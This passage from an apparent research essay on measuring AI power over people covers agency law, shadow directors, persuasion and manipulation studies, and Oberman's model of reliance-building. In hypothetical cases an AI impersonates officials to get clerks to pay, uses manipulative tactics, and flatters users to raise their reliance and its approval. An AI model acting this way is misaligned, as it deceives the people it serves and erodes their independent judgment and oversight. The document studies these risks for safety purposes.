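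Under agency law, the company's liability to outsiders would depend on what the finance director had done. If the AI broke into her account and sent an order to a supplier, the company probably wouldn't have to pay, because nothing she did led the supplier to trust the order. If she had let the AI write in her name, or knew it was doing so and warned nobody, the company might have to pay. The clerk would obey in either case, since she can't tell which had happened. A measure of the AI's power should therefore count the clerk's obedience even if the finance director did nothing to cause it.

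Developers could estimate borrowed authority by sending people the same request twice, once openly from the AI and once apparently from an official. If 8 clerks in 100 pay when the AI asks in its own name, and 60 pay when the finance director seems to be asking, borrowed authority accounts for 52 of the 60 payments. Companies already run similar tests by sending their staff fake phishing emails.

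An AI that borrows an official's authority can use it only as far as people think that authority extends. A finance director can order a clerk to make a payment, but a nurse would ignore her if she tried to change a patient's medication. But an AI can impersonate the finance director to the clerk and a senior doctor to the nurse, so it may be able to direct more people than any of the officials it impersonates.

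This power can also outlast the AI's official role. Under the Restatement, ending an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end her apparent authority, which lasts as long as outsiders can reasonably believe she still has actual authority. Similarly, if a department withdraws an AI that used to send out the department's instructions, people who haven't heard may still act on the AI's messages.

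An AI can borrow an official's authority without deceiving him. If a minister lets it send orders in his name that he hasn't read, his officials will obey them as they would obey him. The law may require him to make some of these decisions personally, and under the Restatement, an agent's performance of an act that can't be delegated doesn't count as the principal's. A court might therefore rule that an order to close a hospital was invalid, but the officials could have closed it by then.

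### Whom the law holds responsible

Courts have so far attributed the actions of AI systems to the people and companies around them. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares. The chatbot wrongly suggested that customers could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. Moffatt booked a flight and later claimed $880 as the difference in price. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, as Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

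Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It said the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website (quoted in Low, 2024).

The decision rested on negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found all five required elements: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement through the chatbot was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt relied on the statement, and that reliance caused a loss. The tribunal didn't need to decide whether the chatbot had apparent authority to offer a discount. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis,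 so it shouldn't carry much weight as a precedent.

The chatbot had influence because it was on the airline's own website, which customers trusted. Nothing suggests that it was steering them towards any particular outcome, so the case is poor evidence of power. But a chatbot instructed to sell the most expensive tickets could have used the same trust to do so.

In *Amazon v Perplexity*, decided on 4 August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit attributed an AI agent's acts to its user. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

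Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of its store, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. In March a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, even if customers had let the Assistant into their accounts.

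The appeals court lifted the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. Only the user's browser communicated directly with Amazon's servers. The statute concerns access by a person, and the judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) adds that the judges resolved any ambiguity against liability because the statute also creates crimes, and that ruling for Amazon might have exposed ordinary users to prosecution.

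The ruling addresses only Amazon's chances of success, and the judges left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. The Software & Information Industry Association supported Amazon's request for a rehearing, arguing that the decision "creates profound uncertainty" about when the operator of an AI agent is responsible for it, as reported in MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep the Assistant out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

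*When the machine gets you in trouble*, a post on the legal blog internetcases, defends the focus on the user, who supplies the objective even if the agent chooses the means. It argues that future cases should depend less on how autonomous an agent is than on whether its developer designed it to bypass a particular restriction. That is a sensible way to assign liability, but an AI's power depends on how much the user leaves it to decide. If someone asks for a decent kettle and the AI picks one of 300, the AI has chosen which manufacturer gets the user's money. If it makes that choice for a million users, it could put a manufacturer out of business.

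The Assistant also had a form of borrowed authority. It could use the store because it was working through the account of a customer who had agreed to this. Amazon had not agreed, and it complained that Perplexity didn't label the Assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon block them.

These decisions trace an AI's act to a person or a company. A measure of power has to work in the opposite direction, starting with what people did, such as buying one kettle instead of another, and determining how much of it the AI could have changed.

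### The shadow director

British company law comes closer to doing this. Under section 251 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a *shadow director* is a person on whose "directions or instructions" a company's directors are "accustomed to act". Parliament wanted people who run a company to bear some responsibility for it even if they never joined the board. Unlike the presumption of undue influence, this test doesn't require a relationship of trust.

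Witney (2016), in *Duties owed by shadow directors*, argues that it is quite hard for an outsider to become a shadow director. The directors must habitually follow the outsider's instructions, and the outsider must control all of them or at least a "governing majority". Courts have been reluctant to treat lenders as shadow directors, even though lenders often impose conditions on companies in difficulty. In one case the judge noted that the directors "were quite free to take the offer or leave it".

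The leading case is *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another*, reported in 2001 and usually spelled *Deverell*. According to Vistra's *The Deverell case*, the trial judge thought that a board must have put itself in a "subservient role", doing what the outsider told it and using no substantial judgment of its own. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Morritt accepted that subservience might be enough but said it was not always necessary. Nobody had to show that the directors' action was "mechanical rather than considered". If they usually took the outsider's advice, it didn't matter that they made their own decisions when he gave none.

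Morritt also held that advice can amount to direction, since Parliament would hardly have needed an exception for professional advice if advice never counted. A board that habitually follows an outsider's suggestions may therefore be acting on his directions. CMS's *Shadow directors* summarises the requirement as "real influence" over the company's affairs, which has to cover its core activities but not everything the company does.

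### Is the minister accustomed to act on the AI's instructions?

Section 251 doesn't apply to the minister, who isn't a company director, or to the AI, which isn't a person. But lawyers have begun to consider AI systems that advise boards. Such a system can direct a board without having a vote if the board habitually takes its advice. Bell's *Corporate Responsibility and Directors’ Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses whether AI bots could be liable as shadow directors. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* reports that in 2024 an Abu Dhabi company appointed an AI called Aiden Insight as a non-voting observer on its board, and an Australian property institute appointed a virtual adviser called Alice Ing.

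By the end of the year, the minister clearly meets the habit test. Under *Deverell*, he would meet it even if he thought about every recommendation before signing, or made his own decisions on subjects the AI hasn't covered. The test also suits gradual influence, because it depends on a pattern of decisions and no single signature has to look suspicious.

As a measure of power, though, the habit test has the same weakness as counting how often people follow an AI's recommendations, because it doesn't distinguish a minister who would reject unsound recommendations from one who would sign them. Morritt had good reason not to require mechanical obedience, since a person can run a company through directors who think about what he tells them. But an AI could get a minister who considers advice carelessly to sign much more than one who considers it carefully. A minister's habit of agreeing is better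 treated as a reason to test him with unsound recommendations than as a measure of the AI's power.

The requirement to control a majority also misses some power. Suppose a committee of nine decides by majority vote, and four members always vote as an AI recommends. The AI needs only one more vote. If each of the other five independently has an even chance of voting the same way, the AI gets its result about 97 per cent of the time. Yet if the committee were a company's board, the AI probably wouldn't count as a shadow director.

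### Professional advice

Under the Act, a person doesn't become a shadow director just because the directors act on advice that person gives "in a professional capacity". ICAEW's *Shadow directors must face up to risks* lists accountants, lawyers, property advisers and bankers as exempt. The current text of *Part 10 A company's directors* also excludes advice that someone gives while exercising a statutory function and advice from government ministers acting in that role.

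If a lawyer and an AI give a board the same sound advice about a lease, it seems arbitrary to count only the AI's influence as power. The exception also lets boards follow expert advice without turning their advisers into directors. A similar exception for AI would avoid discouraging useful systems.

But professional advisers are subject to other controls. A solicitor owes duties to her client, who can sue her, and a regulator can end her career, so she has a reason to be careful before she gives any advice. An AI owes no duties and has no career to lose. Its developer or operator may have to pay for bad advice, as Air Canada did, and may be able to withdraw the system. But withdrawing an AI that does most of a department's analysis would be much more disruptive than replacing one solicitor. The same AI might also give 20 ministers the same unsound advice, which 20 different solicitors would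 be less likely to do.

An article on the legal site Mondaq compares directors' reliance on AI to their reliance on professionals. Directors can defend relying on AI only if it was reasonable to do so, which depends on factors such as whether they had reason to doubt the output and whether the tool was suitable for the decision. This is a good test of whether a director has been careful, but an AI can have a lot of power even over a director who passes, just as it can over a minister who depends on it for good reasons.

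An AI adviser therefore shouldn't qualify for the exception just because it does a professional's job. The case would be stronger if the system advised only within a defined field, and if a person or company owed the minister a professional's duties for its advice and could lose their licence if that advice was negligent. Even then, the exception should change only how much influence the system may have, and the developer should still record that influence in full. A solicitor whose client signs everything she drafts has a good deal of power over that client, although the law doesn't treat her as a director.

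The exception for professional advisers wouldn't cover the AI in the minister case even if the AI were human, because the minister signs whatever it recommends, on any subject. In *Re Kaytech International plc*, Lord Justice Robert Walker described shadow directors as having real influence "otherwise than as a professional adviser". A lawyer who advises a board on its contracts is acting as a professional adviser, but one who also chooses the company's strategy, staff and budget is helping to run it.

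## Persuasion, manipulation and helpful advice

A good solicitor gets her clients to act by explaining the law. Many people would hesitate to call that power. If an AI's power were limited, they would want the limit to cover lies, threats and tricks but not honest explanation. That limit needs a workable definition of manipulation, and it makes sense only if manipulation accounts for most of an AI's influence over people.

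### Four ways to change what someone does

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines *persuasion* as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. *Rational persuasion* offers relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about the persuader's goal, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. *Manipulation* bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias. The paper treats *deception* (deliberately causing a false belief) as a special case of manipulation. *Coercion* is separate because it forcibly narrows a person's options.

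Suppose a doctor wants an elderly patient to get a flu vaccine. He could show her hospital admission figures (rational persuasion), make her feel like a selfish grandmother (manipulation), invent a local outbreak (deception) or refuse to treat her for anything else until she agrees (coercion).

The AI deceives the clerk and uses rational persuasion on the patient. It pays the courier, which is not one of the four methods. By the end of the year, the minister signs whatever it recommends, so it hardly needs to persuade him. Even a complete list of persuasive methods would therefore leave out some of the ways an AI gets people to act.

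### Defining manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum belong to the first group. They define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This covers subliminal advertising, and also a surgeon who says that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation because he knows that "10 per cent die" would put people off. It doesn't cover a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone, because they know what he is doing and why, even though the nagging may work. Nor would it cover a companion chatbot that told its user every evening how lonely it would be without her,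 since that influence would be just as open.

Robert Noggle's account is the best-known version of the view that manipulation is trickery. He argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, when someone dwells on something that hardly matters to their choice. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, manipulates Othello in all three ways.

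Emotional blackmail is harder for Noggle to explain. Suppose a man tells his sister that he will stop speaking to her unless she lends him money, and he means it. Her belief that he will do it is true and her distress is reasonable, so he hasn't put her into a faulty state of mind. Yet most people would say he had manipulated her. The paper *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential one and argues that it "fails where it matters most". Some philosophers say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure, which covers more examples but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

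Trickery accounts also face a problem particular to AI. On Noggle's version, a belief or emotion is faulty if the manipulator regards it as faulty, but an AI system may have no view about which emotions suit a situation. Other philosophers avoid this difficulty by using an objective standard. Under that standard, though, a chatbot that misreads a drug trial and overstates the benefits by mistake would seem to be manipulating its users.

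### Four features that researchers might measure

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses four possible features of manipulation (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) in systems whose designers never meant them to manipulate anyone, and describes difficulties with each.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. For example, a program that recommends videos and earns reward for clicks has an incentive to make its users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to please. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a diagram of the training process and checking whether a path runs from the system's actions, through the user's preferences, to the system's reward. Imitation is a difficult case for this approach. A language model trained to predict internet text may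 learn to write guilt trips because people online write them, even though making readers feel guilty never increased its reward.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. One test they discuss is to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether it adapts its behaviour to match. This definition doesn't capture unplanned manipulation well. A man who sulks whenever his wife goes out may be manipulating her even if he never planned to keep her at home. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulators needn't be aware that they intend to manipulate, as long as they want a result and are reckless about how they get it. A chatbot that has picked up a habit of flattery might similarly manipulate people without planning to.

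Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they were aware of it isn't reliable, because the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead measure how poorly people understand the system. But few drivers know how a satnav chooses a route, so its directions would count as highly covert by that measure, even though nobody thinks they are manipulative.

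Carroll and colleagues cite one definition on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. This definition excludes some influences that seem to bypass reason. When a country registers everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out, many more people stay on the register, largely because opting out takes effort. Few of them are worse off, though one could argue that bypassing their deliberation is itself a harm.

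Harm is the least useful of the four for measuring power. The minister has signed only sound recommendations, so the AI has done him no harm in this sense, however much influence it has. Intent is more useful because a system that adapts its behaviour to keep its influence can probably steer people towards other outcomes too. Incentives depend partly on how much power a system already has. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a system that hardly affects people will usually have no incentive to change them, while one that can easily influence them often will. An adviser that becomes influential by being helpful could therefore acquire an incentive to manipulate.

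### Whether manipulative tactics work

Akbulut and colleagues tested how often an AI model uses manipulative tactics and whether those tactics work. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first answered a question on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how strongly they supported a policy or how they would divide an investment between a safe fund and a risky one.

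About a third of the participants then read one-sided information cards. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. In roughly half of these conversations, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the rest, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. Afterwards everyone gave their opinion again and had chances to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a cash bonus. The charities, funds and health supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers later told the participants this.

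Another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of Gemini's replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had no such instructions.

If these tactics were what moved people, the manipulative instructions should have produced much larger effects. On policy, both sets of instructions changed more opinions than the cards did and led more people to agree to sign a petition, but the two did not differ significantly. In finance, the manipulative instructions were better at strengthening opinions that people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing opinions or getting people to invest their bonus. They reversed significantly more opinions only in health, where the non-manipulative instructions strengthened fewer opinions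 than the cards did.

Individual tactics had mixed results as well. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it maligned others or made the person it was talking to doubt what was going on around them. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting. But Akbulut and colleagues are right to conclude that the frequency of manipulative tactics doesn't consistently predict success. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a test in one country may not predict results in another.

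The experiment doesn't prove that honest argument caused the remaining changes of opinion, because the eight tactics don't cover every kind of manipulation. Participants also didn't know that Gemini had instructions to take a side, so even the less manipulative version didn't meet the researchers' definition of rational persuasion. Still, a rule that counted only those eight tactics would have left out more than nine in ten of that version's replies on policy, where it changed opinions about as often as the manipulative version.

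### Persuading people with facts

Much of an AI's persuasiveness seems to come from the amount of information it provides. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Of the strategies they gave the models, presenting facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology, such as framing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point.

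Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, but models that made more claims also tended to get more of them wrong. Automated fact-checking rated 81 per cent of all claims accurate. For one of the most persuasive models, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, the figure was 62 per cent when its instructions emphasised facts and 78 per cent when they didn't.

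The false claims don't seem to be what changed people's minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

Many of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled humans in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They paired 6,923 people with human or AI persuaders for text conversations, without telling them which they had. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Most later made a second attempt, after two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place.

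| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first column of figures compares each group with a non-political chat. The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other leads. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group the human came from.

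The AI wrote nearly 300 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

In another experiment, the AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3p, compared with 6.6p for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

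Most of these effects wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on opinions, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. One conversation therefore gives an AI little lasting power over most people's opinions, although a brief change may still matter if someone has to vote or sign a contract that day.

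A rule that counts only manipulation would therefore miss much of an AI's influence. An AI limited to true claims might run out of claims to make sooner, and would probably be somewhat less persuasive, but these experiments give little reason to think it would lose most of its effect.

### Whether the change belongs to the listener

People who want to count only manipulation as an AI's power can reply that giving someone reasons respects that person. If an AI shows a voter two studies of rent control and she changes her mind after thinking about them, her new opinion rests on her own judgment, so it seems odd to call her change of mind an exercise of the AI's power.

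This reply holds only if she weighed the reasons. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) contrast weighing an adviser's reasons with *deferring*, or accepting a view because the adviser holds it. They gave 663 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, as agreed, or to someone online for $300. An AI recommended the selfish option each time. It gave some people sensible reasons, some no reasons, and the rest absurd reasons, for example that a laptop might feel underappreciated if it sold for only $200.

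People moved about as far towards the selfish option when the AI gave no reasons as when it gave sensible ones, which suggests that they were mostly deferring to it. Absurd reasons moved them away from that option. In another experiment, an AI that had just given people irrelevant and inappropriate advice on other questions was about as persuasive as one that had given them good advice. At least on small moral questions, people may seem to respond to an AI's reasons when they are responding to its recommendation.

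An AI can also steer someone who does weigh its reasons. The voter's opinion about rent control is her own, but if the AI could have led her to the opposite opinion by showing her two other studies, it had a good deal of control over which opinion she formed. As with the follower, the reply is a good reason to respect her decision, but it doesn't show that the AI lacked power over that decision.

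### The argument that useful advisers have power

If an AI can gain power by giving good reasons, it can presumably gain power by giving good advice. This is awkward for anyone who wants AI systems to be helpful without being powerful. The argument goes:

1. Power over people is the capacity to steer what they do.
2. An adviser whose advice people reliably follow can steer what they do.
3. People reliably follow useful advice.
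4. So useful advisers have power over the people they advise.

The minister case supports the claim that power is a capacity. Developers would want a power penalty partly in case an AI's training didn't work. The objection that an AI which always gives honest advice can't steer people wrongly, because it never would, assumes that the training did work.

People don't reliably follow useful advice. For decades, doctors have told people to exercise, with limited success. But customers tend to prefer advisers whose advice they can act on, and developers have reason to build what customers prefer. So the AI advisers that people use most will probably be ones whose advice they usually follow, and the argument depends on little more than that.

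Oberman supports part of the claim that an adviser can steer people who follow its advice. A language model can recommend almost anything a person could do, including carrying on as they were. When an adviser has that range of options, it never loses power because a person becomes more willing to comply. Advice can also get people to do things they couldn't have managed alone, as when an AI tells someone to drive somewhere and gives turn-by-turn directions.

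The weakness in the argument is that "reliably follow" can mean following good advice or following any advice at all. A mathematics student might accept every proof her teacher shows her for a year because she checks each step and finds it correct, but she would stop him if he tried to prove that seven is even. People who find an adviser useful likewise have a reason to follow its good advice, but the adviser can steer them wherever it likes only if they would also follow its bad advice.

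### A patient who would refuse bad advice

*Conditional compliance* means following advice only after checking that it is sound. It is the strongest reply to the argument that useful advisers have power. Suppose there are ten treatments for a patient's condition, and three of them are sound. If the patient would take whatever the AI recommended, it could steer them to any of the ten. If they would check its advice and refuse unsound treatments, it could steer them only to the three sound ones. If only one treatment were sound, a patient who checked would reject any other recommendation, so the AI would have no power over which treatment they chose.

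The AI's power over the patient in our case depends on whether the patient would have checked the advice, not only on whether they could have. A patient who could phone a pharmacist but never does complies unconditionally. Researchers could measure how common this is by giving volunteers invented symptoms and unsound advice, much as they might test the minister.

Landes and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence that people comply conditionally, since the absurd reasons put them off. The researchers treat this result with caution because they hadn't predicted that these reasons would backfire. The advice was also very easy to reject, since one version cited the predictions of fortune-telling squirrels. The researchers suggest that people ask only whether advice "seems good enough", which would lead them to reject nonsense but accept plausible mistakes. Patients deciding about surgery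 might well be more careful than people deciding what to do with an old laptop.

#### Advice the patient can't check

Conditional compliance protects patients only as far as they can recognise bad advice. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how much participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. The participants had no particular reason to look anything up, but few people could check 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation even if they tried.

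Some medical advice is easy to check. Patients can usually find out from the leaflet in the box whether two common drugs are dangerous together. But most patients can't judge whether an unusual scan justifies an operation. They could ask a specialist who hasn't relied on the same AI, and the AI's power would then depend on how well the specialist spots mistakes.

An imperfect check still reduces the AI's power. If the patient would recognise five of the seven unsound treatments, the AI could steer them to five of the ten treatments instead of all ten. That number may rise again if the patient comes to depend on the AI and stops checking.

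#### True facts that the AI selects

A patient can confirm that everything an AI said was true and still not know what it left out. Suppose someone with a painful knee is choosing between surgery and physiotherapy, and both are reasonable. The AI could probably steer the patient toward surgery by mentioning only that it tends to relieve the pain sooner, or toward physiotherapy by mentioning only surgery's risk of infection and the weeks on crutches.

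To guard against this, the patient would need to know what a fair summary would include, but someone who knew that would hardly need the AI's advice. A rule against manipulation might help in principle, since manipulation doesn't have to involve false statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that selecting accurate information may be manipulative, and Noggle's account covers misdirected attention. But every adviser leaves out most of what it knows, so an investigator would have to work out which omissions mattered.

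Conditional compliance still limits how much the AI can achieve by choosing which facts to present. If surgery would be dangerous for this patient, a careful second opinion would probably reveal it. The AI has the most freedom to steer the patient when every option is defensible, and in those cases the patient has the least to lose.

#### The same advice to millions of people

Advice that makes little difference to each patient can have a large effect when an AI gives it to millions. Suppose ten million people a year ask an AI about high blood pressure, and two drugs from different companies would suit them equally well. Without the AI's advice, half would take each drug. The AI recommends the first drug to everyone, and three in ten of those who would have taken the second switch. That is 1.5 million people, and it raises the first drug's share from 50 to 65 per cent. None of these patients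 is worse off, and they might all have refused a bad drug. But the AI has moved a large part of the market from one company to the other, and could just as easily have done the reverse.

Human doctors have favourite drugs too, but with thousands of doctors, many of these preferences cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues describe a similar risk in politics. Even if every campaign can use the most persuasive AI systems, the companies that supply those systems could influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

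Conditional compliance doesn't help here, because neither drug would be a bad recommendation. The AI in the patient case could therefore have considerable power over the companies that make the drugs, even if it has almost no power to harm a patient who checks its recommendations.

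## Measuring influence over people as power

A power penalty needs a number for P, and researchers have proposed several formulas that could supply one. Few of these researchers were considering an AI that acts through a person, such as a clerk or minister, so it isn't obvious what each formula would count in that case.

### Decisions over time

Most of the formulas use a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model of somebody making a series of decisions. At each step, the world is in some state and the decision-maker takes an action. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state and the reward, a number that measures how well things went. For a driver, the state might be the junction she has reached, and the action might be the turn she takes there.

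Decision-makers in these models usually value later rewards less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 0.60 today, and a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 20 in total. A patient decision-maker has a γ close to 1. An AI system's γ depends largely on how people train and deploy it. A system that earns reward only for its current reply has a γ of 0, while one that earns reward for keeping a customer for years has a γ close to 1.

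### Oberman's model of advice

Oberman models advice as a decision process with many rounds. In each round the AI sends a message that recommends an action. With probability ε the person does what the message recommends, and with probability 1 − ε they follow their default:

behaviour = (1 − ε) × default + ε × advised action

The number ε is the *influence coefficient*. Say a driver normally crosses the river by the bridge, and an AI tells her to take the tunnel. If ε is 0.3, she takes the tunnel three times in ten. The AI has no influence over her at ε = 0 and fully determines her choice at ε = 1.

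The influence coefficient, ε, depends on how often a person would have followed the opposite recommendation, not on how often they agree with the recommendations they get. The minister would have signed the opposite recommendation in 190 of 200 cases, so his ε is about 0.95, regardless of how many of the 200 decisions he would have reached on his own.

Other models of advice treat influence as fixed, but in Oberman's it changes with every message:

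new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how much the message builds the person's reliance on the AI, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If ε starts at 0.3, η is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, one message raises ε to 0.307. Growth slows as ε rises because less of the person's behaviour is still independent. If the AI builds reliance in every round, ε settles at η/(η + δ), which is one half when η and δ are equal.

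A message can build reliance on an AI regardless of what it recommends. For example, the AI can flatter the driver while telling her to take the bridge, which she would have done anyway. Someone who checked only whether each message changed her route would miss any reliance the flattery built.

### What the AI can change and what the person can guarantee

Oberman defines the AI's power as the greatest distance from the default that it could produce by choosing its messages. The distance is the *total variation*, the largest difference the AI can make to the probability of any event. In one round this is at most ε, so the AI's power over the driver's choice of crossing is 0.3. Over many rounds, Oberman compares what fraction of the time the person spends in each state, and what they do there, with and without the AI's influence.

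The person's power, for each goal they might have, is the best result they can guarantee whatever messages the AI sends. Consider a man who each day either practises the piano, which he values at 1, or watches television, which he values at 0. Alone, he would practise every day. If ε is 0.3, an AI that always recommended television could keep him from the piano three days in ten, so he can guarantee an average of only 0.7 a day. An AI that always told him to practise would never keep him from the piano, but he could still guarantee only 0.7, which puts the AI in the position of Pettit's kind master.

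Oberman proves that more influence never increases what the person can guarantee and may reduce it. An AI with more influence can imitate one with less by using the surplus to recommend whatever the person was going to do anyway, so the worst it can do is at least as bad. The argument requires that the AI can recommend every action the person could take. If it could recommend only television but wanted the man to practise, extra influence would work against that goal. A chatbot can recommend almost anything, so the requirement is reasonable.

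The loss can't exceed ε/(1 − γ)². With a γ of 0.95, that limit is 400 × ε. The most the person could ever have is 20, so the limit is no longer useful once ε reaches 5 per cent. A small chance of diversion in each round adds up over a long relationship, and one bad diversion can spoil everything that follows.

This measure of the AI's power ignores how much the outcome matters, a weakness that Oberman accepts. An AI that could determine the colour of ink a minister signs with would score the same as one that could equally reliably determine whether he declared war. A developer who used total variation in a power penalty would need to weight outcomes by their importance.

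### When building reliance pays

Suppose the AI's reward is the approval users give its messages. In Oberman's example, a plain and helpful answer earns 1 point. A flattering message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it earns 0.9, which is c = 0.1 less. Users who rely on the AI question its answers less and rate them more highly, which adds α × ε to the approval for every message. Oberman sets α at 1 and η at 0.01, with no fading.

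The first flattering message loses the AI 0.1 points and raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 points to every later round. With a γ of 0.95, those later points are worth 0.19 today, nearly twice the loss. With a γ of 0.90, they are worth only 0.09, so an AI seeking approval would do better to give plain answers. The gain equals the loss when γ is about 0.909, the threshold of patience.

Each further message increases ε by less than the one before. With a γ of 0.95, flattery stops being worthwhile after 64 messages, when ε reaches about 0.47. From then on, the AI's best policy is to give plain answers and receive the extra approval. Nearly half of the person's behaviour follows its advice even after the flattery stops.

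Short sessions can remove the AI's reason to start flattering. Suppose ε returns to zero after every session. In a session of 15 rounds, a flattering message in the first round has 14 rounds to raise approval, and the extra approval is worth about 0.097, slightly less than the AI loses by sending the message. In a session of 16 rounds, the extra approval is worth about 0.102, so the AI gains by sending exactly one flattering message.

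Oberman correctly presents the change between 15 and 16 rounds as a switch in the best policy, but its effect is tiny. The AI gains about 0.002 points, and its influence rises from zero to 1 per cent. Influence becomes substantial in longer sessions. In a 50-round session, the best policy is to open with 27 flattering messages, which raises ε to about 0.24.

The same formulas show how the result depends on patience:

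| Patience (γ) | Does building reliance pay? | Influence at which it stops paying | Messages needed | Longest session with no reason to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | No | – | – | Any length |
| 0.95 | Yes | 0.47 | 64 | 15 rounds |
| 0.99 | Yes | 0.90 | 229 | 11 rounds |

In this example, sessions of 11 rounds would be short enough no matter how patient the AI is, because it needs ten later rounds just to recover 0.1 points at 0.01 points a round.

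All of this assumes that flattery lowers approval at the time. Oberman notes that if it didn't, the threshold of patience would fall to zero. Real flattery may even raise approval immediately, since users in Sharma and colleagues' study gave high ratings to the more disempowering conversations. In that case, even an AI trained one reply at a time could learn to flatter, and short sessions wouldn't remove the incentive. Measuring c in real conversations would therefore be more useful than refining the rest of the example.

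### Checks, caps and resets

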